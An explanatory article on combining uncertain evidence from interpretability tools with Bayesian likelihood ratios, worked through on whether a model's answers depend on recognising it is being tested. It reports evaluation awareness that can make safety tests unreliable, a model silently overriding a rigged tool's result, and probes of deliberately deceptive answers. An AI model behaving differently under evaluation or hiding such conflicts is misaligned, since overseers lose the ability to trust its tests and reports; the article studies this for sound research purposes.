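# Combining uncertain evidence from several interpretability tools about one model

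## The tools and the arithmetic of evidence

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs, examining its internal workings as well as its answers. They have many tools for this, but none is conclusive, so an investigator studying one language model will often have several partial results. Suppose that three tools have each given a positive result, and that each result could be a false alarm. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how confident to be, which requires combining the three results.

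Researchers already combine evidence from several tools informally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a session in which Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model, had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. To find out why, the researchers first used a method that translates a model's internal state into English. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, and it also suggested that the model had computed the answer before the tool replied. They count the graph as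 corroboration. The strength of that corroboration should be quantified, and probability theory gives a way to calculate it if the investigator can supply the right numbers.

### What the tools do

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each component reads the current list and adds its own output to it. The activations at any depth are therefore the original encoding of the token plus everything that earlier components have added. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, this lets researchers break the computation down into contributions from individual parts. Researchers can read and change any of the activations,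 but it is hard to know what they mean.

A **probe** is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses sentiment as an example. The researcher collects the activations that cheerful and gloomy sentences produce, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on new sentences. If it classifies these accurately, the activations carry information about sentiment, though the model may not use that information.

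Probes can be very simple. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to build one for whether a model is facing a test. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Averaging the differences between their activations gave a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. In all six models studied, the score at the best layer separated benchmark questions from ordinary user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

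**Attribution** scores each input, or each internal component, by how much it contributed to an output. One method is to delete a word from the prompt and record how far the probability of the output falls. Another is to calculate the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input and doesn't require a separate run of the model for every deletion. Both methods can also score internal components. If a model may be reacting to a test, a phrase such as "you will be graded" might get a high score.

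An **intervention** removes or replaces an internal activation to see whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with two unfinished sentences, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying an activation from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". Heidari and colleagues used a gentler version on four of their models, pushing the activations along the probe's direction while the model was writing. A second language model then scored how plainly the text showed awareness of a test, on a scale from 0 to 3. The push raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

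**Circuit analysis** is the search for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a behaviour. One well-known circuit completes repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the circuit makes B more likely as the next token. It consists of two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The earlier head attaches to B a record of the token before it, and the later head uses that record to find B and copy it. Some researchers look for circuits by removing connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal affects the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, the usual test is whether the circuit recovers the full model's performance on a set of relevant prompts.

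Two newer tools also come up often. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into a large number of features, ideally ones that a person can name. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle directly whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, with the two options in both orders in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

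### A claim to test

Arithmetic needs a definite claim. Let H, the hypothesis, be "the model's answer depends on an internal representation that it is being tested".

H matters because a safety test is informative only if the model behaves much the same outside the test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model frequently remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable. H is also unresolved. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, and that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

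Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which this question arises. An early snapshot of the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it, and it behaved well. The conversation never mentioned graders, but translations of the model's activations described the conversation as a graded exercise, and one called it a "reward-model scoring example". For this conversation, H is the claim that the model's good conduct depended on that representation.

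Suppose an investigator gives H a probability of 0.2, called the **prior**, before using any tool. Suppose the investigator also knows how often each tool gives a positive result when H is true and when it is false. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Tool | Chance of a positive result if H is true | Chance of a positive result if H is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
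| Probe | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Circuit analysis | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |

The **likelihood ratio** in the last column is the second column divided by the third. It is how many times more probable a positive result is if H is true than if H is false. A positive result with a ratio of 1 would be no evidence for H. Circuit analysis has the worst hit rate of the three, missing four true cases in ten, but a positive result from it is the strongest evidence in the table because it so rarely gives a false alarm. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, covers this point under the heading "Evidence Lives in the Denominator".

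### Multiplying the evidence

The calculation is simplest in **odds**, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A prior of 0.2 makes the odds 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, which a gambler would call one to four. For a piece of evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives two equations:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence. If the investigator divides the first equation by the second, P(E) cancels, and what remains is a short rule:

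posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The **posterior** is the degree of confidence after seeing the evidence. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, gives the same derivation and adds that the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are conditionally independent. This step matters when combining evidence from several tools.

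In the example, the probe multiplies the odds by 3, from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. Attribution multiplies them by 4, to 3, which is a probability of 75%. Circuit analysis multiplies them by 6, to 18, which is a probability of 18/19, or 94.7%. The order makes no difference, because the combined ratio is always 3 × 4 × 6 = 72.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, H is true in 200 and false in 800. All three tools give a positive result in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 43.2% of the true cases, about 86, and in 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6% of the false cases, about 5. So H is true in about 86 of the roughly 91 cases with three positives.

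If the prior is 0.01 instead, the same three results multiply odds of 1 to 99 by 72, which gives a probability of 42%. H is still more likely to be false than true, even though all three tools gave positive results, because true cases are now so rare that the few false alarms outnumber them.

It is useful to report the combined ratio separately from the posterior, because the posterior also depends on the prior. The prior is a judgement, which *Phantom Evidence* describes as subjective and drawn from a field's background knowledge. Two investigators may agree on the combined ratio of 72 but hold priors that differ by a factor of twenty. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, and adding weights is equivalent to multiplying ratios. In base 10, the three weights in the example are 0.48, 0.60 and 0.78, which sum to 1.86.

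Negative results belong in the calculation too. If the circuit search had found nothing, its ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, and the final probability would have been 57%. An investigator who left out the failed search and reported only the probe and the attribution would have gotten 75%.

This multiplication relies on **conditional independence**, which means that once the investigator knows whether H is true, one tool's result gives no further information about another's. This must hold both when H is true and when H is false. The results can still be correlated when H is unknown. In the example, a positive probe result raises the chance of a positive attribution result from 32% to 46%, because it makes H more likely and a true H makes a positive attribution more likely. The multiplication is still valid in that case. But if a false alarm from the probe makes a false alarm from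 attribution more likely, the 4 must be replaced with attribution's likelihood ratio among cases where the probe has already given a positive result.

The assumption is tempting because it saves a lot of work. An investigator who makes it needs only two numbers per tool, or six for three tools, and can measure each tool by itself. Fully describing how three yes-or-no results behave together without the assumption takes 14 numbers. For ten tools, the assumption reduces the count from 2,046 to 20.

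### What the 94.7% depends on

The arithmetic is sound, but the reliability of the figure depends on whether the tools test the same claim, whether their error rates are known, and whether their errors are correlated.

H is the claim that the model's answer *depends* on a representation. A probe can show that the representation is there, and an attribution score may show only that some words in the prompt mattered. Neither finding is quite the same as H, so the rates in the table must be for H itself, not for whatever each tool finds most easily. This can be hard to check in published work. *Position* (2026), which audited ten papers on topics including probing, circuits and sparse autoencoders, argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

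Error rates are even harder to estimate, because measuring how often a tool gives a false alarm about H requires cases in which H is known to be false. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, we can't observe whether a model truly believes it is being tested, so they compared test transcripts with transcripts of real use. Among 50 sessions in which people at Anthropic had used its coding assistant, their method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Treating the resulting 4% as a false-alarm rate assumes that the model never suspects a test during real work. Even then, it would be a rate for awareness of a test, not for an answer that depends on that awareness.

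An error rate measured on one set of prompts also may not carry over to another. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes for test awareness, trained in the standard way, largely track the layout of benchmark questions. Such a probe might rarely give false alarms on casual chat but give them constantly on ordinary requests that look like exam questions. Better training can help. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a paired design that separates format from context recovers a genuine signal. Activation oracles may have no usable error rate at all. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes a warning from one oracle's developers that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

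An exam-like layout could also mislead both the probe and the attribution in the same case, which would make the second positive result worth less than its ratio of 4. *Phantom Evidence* describes how positive results that share a shortcut provide only as much evidence as a smaller, effective number of results, so adding more of them soon contributes almost nothing. In the extreme case, where two further tools always repeat the probe's result, the combined ratio is 3 instead of 72, and the investigator should have reported 43% instead of 94.7%.

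## What each tool's result is evidence for

A probe, an attribution score and a circuit search can all give positive results on the same model while supporting three different claims, so the investigator has to work out which claim each result supports before combining the results.

### Four claims about one concept

People often run four claims together:

- Decodability: an outsider can read the concept from the model's activations.
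- Use: the model's output depends on that representation of the concept.
- Location: a named set of components carries the concept to the output.
- Algorithm: those components follow a stated procedure, such as "look for signs of grading and, if there are any, refuse".

H is the claim that the model uses the information. If H is true, the information must be somewhere in the activations, though a simple probe may not find it. H does not specify which components are involved or what they compute.

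*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims like these using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The bottom rung is association (does A go with B?), the middle rung is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top rung is the counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal. H is high on the ladder, and when it concerns a single conversation, as in the case from Anthropic's system card, it is a counterfactual claim. Even a successful intervention is usually not enough to establish that, because it shows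 only an average effect over many prompts.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They judged that readers could interpret about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. This is a broad criterion because it depends on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

| Tool | What a positive result bears on directly | What else must be true for it to support H |
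|---|---|---|
| Probe | Decodability | Later layers read the information that the probe found |
| Attribution | How sensitive this output is to an input or component | The input or component matters because it conveys "this is a test" |
| Intervention | Use, on the prompts tested | The edit changed the concept and little else |
| Circuit analysis | Location | The circuit carries this concept, and the answer in question runs through it |

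Attribution fits the four claims least well. A high score for the words "you will be graded" is some evidence that the model used those words, but it might have used them as a cue to write formally. Using gradient-based scores also requires assuming that the effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of a large one. To make a claim about location from any of the first three tools, the investigator has to assume that no other components do the same job. To make a claim about the algorithm from any of these tools or from circuit analysis, the investigator has to assume that no other procedure fits the same results.

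### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the first well-known test of whether a model uses a property that can be decoded from its activations. They expected that removing a property the model uses would make its predictions worse. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They deleted the directions that the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

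| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

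The probe could easily read phrase starts from BERT, but removing them did not make BERT worse at predicting words. The probe could also read part of speech, and removing that did hurt prediction. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property hurt prediction.

The dependency row shows why the control matters. Removing dependency information meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random dimensions was almost as destructive. The collapse to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT needs dependency information. The phrase-start result is limited because the deletion took place at the last layer, and the researchers suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by then. An experiment like this can only show that a property is unused from the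 point of deletion on.

### Readable without being used, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected a model's output. They trained an image transformer to count black squares and rectangles. This kind of model splits an image into patches and has activations for each patch and for a summary token, from which it computes its answer. The researchers took an image with two shapes and made a copy with one shape erased and the other unchanged. When they copied the remaining shape's middle-layer activations from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Those activations must have carried information about the total, but probes on such patches recovered the count poorly at those layers. In the final layers, probes on the same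 kind of patch were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations did not change the answer.

Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in layers near the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the token is still collecting information in the middle layers, which would dilute anything copied in. They saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

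In the running example, a negative probe result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, so it divides the odds on H by seven. This is right only if the probe finds the representation in nine out of ten cases where the model uses it. The counting model used information that a linear probe mostly missed, though the dataset had only 1,000 images and a better-trained probe might have found more.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked decodability and use through training in Pythia language models of six sizes, each saved at eight points. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size, but the largest model's own answers were hardly better than guesses and improved only gradually after that. Xun also pushed the activations along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, this had no more effect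 than a random push. It made the answers worse in four and better in one.

In this experiment, representations hardly became causal, although the paper's subtitle says that they become readable before they become causal. The experiment may have been too weak to detect a causal effect. Xun edited one direction at one site, the tasks were narrow, and at the two largest model sizes the measurement noise exceeded the largest effect in the study. A repeat on two models from another family gave weak evidence for the same result.

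In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively about whether factual statements were true. A probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at the probe's layer into 16,384 features, removed 16 at a time, and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False".

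| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 features most aligned with the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and by how strongly they fire | 17.6% |
| 16 features with the highest gradient scores (attribution) | 5.4% |
| 16 features ranked high by both the probe and the gradient | 12.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

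Removing the whole direction changed almost a fifth of the answers (last row), so the 6.1% does not show that the model makes no use of what the probe reads. But it would be a mistake to use geometry alone to identify the features that affect the answers. The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score over three times as far as the features that ranked high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. Attribution alone did no better than geometry. The effective edits also did not make the model honest. In one run, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results all come from one model and one layer.

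### Why an intervention can fail

If an intervention has no effect, the model may not use the concept, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

The probe may have supplied the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens with the simplest kind of regression probe. Split the activations into uncorrelated directions, and the weight that the probe gives to each one is

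weight = covariance with the concept / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations barely vary has a tiny denominator, so a small chance correlation with the concept earns it an enormous weight. The probe then points mostly along directions that the model ignores. A penalty keeps the denominator from getting too small.

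They tested this on Llama-2-7B, asking it for the birth years of 8,000 people. They replaced the part of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. The average squared error was 13.7 both with no edit and with the unpenalised probe's direction, but 7.1 with the penalised probe's. Yet the unpenalised probe had fitted the birth years much more closely, at least on the prompts used to train it. Earlier work had already established that the model uses a birth-year direction, so the intervention failed here because of the probe. The researchers chose the penalty by how well the resulting direction worked in interventions, which an investigator can't do without running interventions.

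A second explanation is that other components make up for the loss. GPT-2-small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the name. According to Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest. Attribution can also miss the backup heads. The best attribution score that Gong and colleagues computed on the intact model identified them with an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.941 when they measured how much each head's importance grew after removing the main three. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the backup heads already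 act as counterweights in the intact model, rather than switching on in response to damage. On either account, a small effect from removing the three heads is poor evidence that the model was not using them.

The edit may also have been too small or too blunt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that pushing a test-awareness direction at one layer barely affected how well three models could tell evaluations from real use. In a fourth model, a push at three layers raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, depending on the sign of the push, and random pushes did not reproduce this. The comparison is only suggestive because both the models and the number of layers differed. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a blunt edit in two models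 that can interpret and generate images. Probes could read spatial information in the pathway for interpreting images, but removing it also damaged other abilities, so the researchers found no edit there that affected only spatial reasoning.

Successful interventions also need careful interpretation. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction can control a behaviour without being the variable the model normally uses to produce it. A strong intervention may put the activations in a state that no ordinary prompt would cause.

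### From a circuit to an algorithm

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour shows that its components are sufficient for that behaviour on the prompts tested, but other circuits may also be sufficient. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two different algorithms for the task and found that both matched the network perfectly under intervention.

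These are toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, so language models might have fewer. But nobody can do the exhaustive search on a language model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts that define a behaviour led to markedly different circuits. The search method matters too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that, in a chain where every component must work, corrupting activations one at a time finds all the components, while restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run finds only the last. Two investigators could therefore publish different circuits for the same behaviour without either making an error.

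### When a disagreement is only apparent

Suppose the probe for test awareness is positive, and removing the representation leaves the answer unchanged. We should expect both results if the model encodes the fact that it is being tested and does nothing with it, so they are compatible even though they may look like one vote for H and one against.

Splitting H into two linked claims shows this. The first claim is that the model encodes "this is a test", with a probability of 0.4. The second is that, if it does, the answer depends on that encoding, with a probability of 0.5. H requires both, so its prior is still 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose the probe gives a positive result in 90% of cases where the model encodes the concept and 10% of cases where it does not, which agrees with the table in the running example. H is false in 80% of all cases: 20% are "encoded but unused" and 60% are "not encoded".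 The probe's false-alarm rate for H is therefore (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.3, as before. In three-quarters of those false alarms, the probe correctly detected the encoding.

We can now add an intervention that changes the answer in 70% of cases where the model uses the representation and in 10% of other cases. These rates are also invented.

| State of the model | Before any tool | After a positive probe | After a failed intervention as well |
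|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used (H) | 20% | 43% | 20% |
| Encoded but unused | 20% | 43% | 60% |
| Not encoded | 60% | 14% | 20% |

After the two results, the probability that the model encodes the concept has doubled, from 40% to 80%, and "encoded but unused" has become the leading explanation. An investigator who tracked only H, which is back at 20%, might think the results had cancelled out.

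The split also shows how little a second probe can add. Multiplying the odds by 3 twice would raise the probability of H from 20% to 69%. But if two probes err independently about the encoding, two positive results raise it only to 49%, and more probes cannot raise it past 50%, because a positive result is equally likely whether or not the model uses the encoded representation. Dempster-Shafer theory handles this differently, by assigning the probe's support to the two "encoded" states together without dividing it between them.

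Heidari and colleagues found that their probe's score hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested (the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models), even though pushing activations along the probe's direction made such remarks more common. These findings are compatible because at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of test awareness, which left little variation for the probe to predict, and because a deliberate push can have effects that ordinary variation along the direction does not.

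### Restating H

Instead of splitting H, we can word it so that every tool gives evidence about it. H could be "On these prompts, the model's answer would change if the part of the activations in layers 10 to 20 that marks a test took the value it has on matched prompts with no sign of a test." The probe is used to find that part, using pairs of prompts with the same layout. Attribution should then score how much that part contributes to the answer, instead of scoring words in the prompt. The intervention replaces the part's value, and the circuit search is used to look for the components that write to that part and read from it. Each tool still needs its own error rates, but they now apply to the same claim.

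A description of a probe's result has to name the variable the probe actually tracks. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied states in a model's written reasoning from which a probe could read an answer. Swapping these states changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no swap. The probe seems to have been reading what the model was about to write rather than what it had decided. This was an exploratory test, and the paper warns against concluding that the final answer is insensitive to these states. Similarly, a probe that tracks the layout of exam questions can be mistaken for one that tracks whether the model recognizes it is being tested.

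If two interventions on the same variable, in the same layers and on the same prompts, still give opposite results about whether the model uses that variable, at least one of them has gone wrong. The one that changed the model's answer usually deserves more weight, provided that random edits of the same size did not change it, because an intervention can fail for many reasons even when the model uses the variable. The investigator can also check whether the failed edit changed the representation at all, by running a separately trained probe on the edited activations. If the probe still classifies them as "test", the edit did not remove the concept, and its failure is little evidence about H.

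## How strong one tool's evidence is

The error rates in the running example are invented. To measure real ones, an investigator runs the tool on cases where they already know whether H is true, and counts how often each score occurs. The likelihood ratio for a score is its frequency among the true cases divided by its frequency among the false cases.

### From a score to a ratio

Suppose the investigator runs the probe on 100 true cases and 100 false ones. These counts are also invented, but they match the probe's rates of 0.9 and 0.3.

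| Probe score | True cases | False cases | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H, from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 6 | 10 | 71% |
| Middle | 30 | 24 | 1.25 | 24% |
| Low | 10 | 70 | 0.14 | 3% |

If high and middle scores both count as positive, the ratio is 90/30, or 3, as before. But grouping them loses information, because a high score is strong evidence and a middle score is hardly any evidence. Where possible, the investigator should use the ratio for the score they got.

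The counts also need to be large. Six false alarms in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, so the ratio of 10 could be anything from about 5 to 27. If a tool gives no false alarms in 20 false cases, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so its ratio can't be treated as infinite.

Attribution scores need the same treatment. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to carry out a task through a circuit they had chosen, so they knew which connections belonged to it. Five versions of a fast attribution method ranked the connections with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81, while random scores had an AUROC of 0.44. These figures are useful for comparing methods, but an AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't give the likelihood ratio for any particular score. The researchers also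 knew only where the circuit was, so an investigator who cares about H would need different cases.

Circuits are usually scored by faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit recovers. A score of 0 means the circuit does only as well as a model with every component knocked out, and 1 means it matches the full model. The score is not a probability, so a faithfulness of 0.92 doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the circuit is the mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and -0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. But a search on an equal mixture of the two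 tasks found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. High faithfulness is therefore very weak evidence that one mechanism handles all the prompts, because a circuit can easily score high when the model uses two.

### Why 95% accuracy is not 95% confidence

A probe that is right about 95% of true cases and 95% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, for a positive result. That result raises the probability of H to 83% if the prior was 20%, but only to 16% if the prior was 1%. The probe's accuracy is the same for both priors, so it can't be the probability of H.

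A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms. If 95% of the prompts in an evaluation set are ordinary requests, a probe that labels every prompt ordinary is 95% accurate but useless, because it misses all the others.

The probability of H after a positive result is even lower if the 95% refers to detecting whether the model encodes "this is a test", rather than detecting H. With the previous section's split of cases, the false-alarm rate for H is (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) / 0.8 = 0.275. The likelihood ratio is then about 3.5, and the probability of H after a positive result is 46%.

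Even the claim about encoding may be wrong, because the probe may have learned the task by itself.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. There is no reason for a language model to represent these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. They defined the probe's **selectivity** as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

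| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large one is almost as accurate on nonsense tags. If an investigator counted any accuracy above 90% as a positive result, only the large probe would give a false alarm on this control task. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

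*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike ordinary language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe simply memorises each word's tag. The real and control tasks therefore require somewhat different skills. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy must then depend partly on the model's activations, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone. Control tasks are still used, and Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey.

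Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task, so I would not subtract it from anything or use it in Bayes' theorem. A false-alarm rate is a frequency over many cases. An investigator can estimate this rate by training the same kind of probe on many control tasks and finding the fraction that pass the threshold for a positive result.

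### Random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond just by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. This can happen because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. "Dreadful" and "delightful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which goes with which label. The paper also collects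 reports of other tools, including attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, producing plausible results on random networks.

Their remedy is to run the same tool on many copies of the network with fresh random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The test compared the trained network with 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or 0.048. To pass the usual threshold of 0.05, the trained network had to beat all 20.

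The first experiment used linear probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences. Trained BERT did much better than random guessing at every layer, but it did not pass the new test at any layer. In a part-of-speech experiment with 500 sentences, only the middle layers passed. An investigator who had compared BERT only with random guessing would have reported a positive result for sentiment at every layer.

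The sentiment result means that this probe's accuracy on this dataset is poor evidence that training put a representation of sentiment in BERT. It doesn't establish that BERT fails to encode sentiment. With 20 random networks, just one scoring well by chance is enough to make a layer fail the test, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

The p-value also gives only the denominator of a likelihood ratio. The numerator is the probability that a layer that encodes the concept would get the same result. Suppose a layer beats all 20 random networks, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. If 60% of layers that encode the concept would do so, the ratio is about 0.6/0.048, or 13. If the test is so insensitive that only 10% of them would, the ratio is about 2.

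Comparison with a random network is a fairly weak test, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is a very low bar. In the running example, H is false for a fully trained model that recognises tests but ignores the fact, and for one that reacts only to the layout of exam questions. Both could cause false alarms in a probe far more often than a random network would. A false-alarm rate from random networks is therefore likely to be too low, and the investigator should also include trained models and matched prompts for which H is known to be false.

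### Circuits that change from run to run

Circuit searches can also give different results for the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this to variation in the scores the searches use. They tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences about Mary and John. For each connection in the model, they replaced its activation and measured the exact effect on the model's answer, one prompt at a time. The effects typically varied between prompts by about half their average size. Most circuit searches use a faster approximation based on gradients, and those scores often varied by more than their average.

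They then drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and repeated the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. The results were less stable for the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters, than for the much smaller GPT-2.

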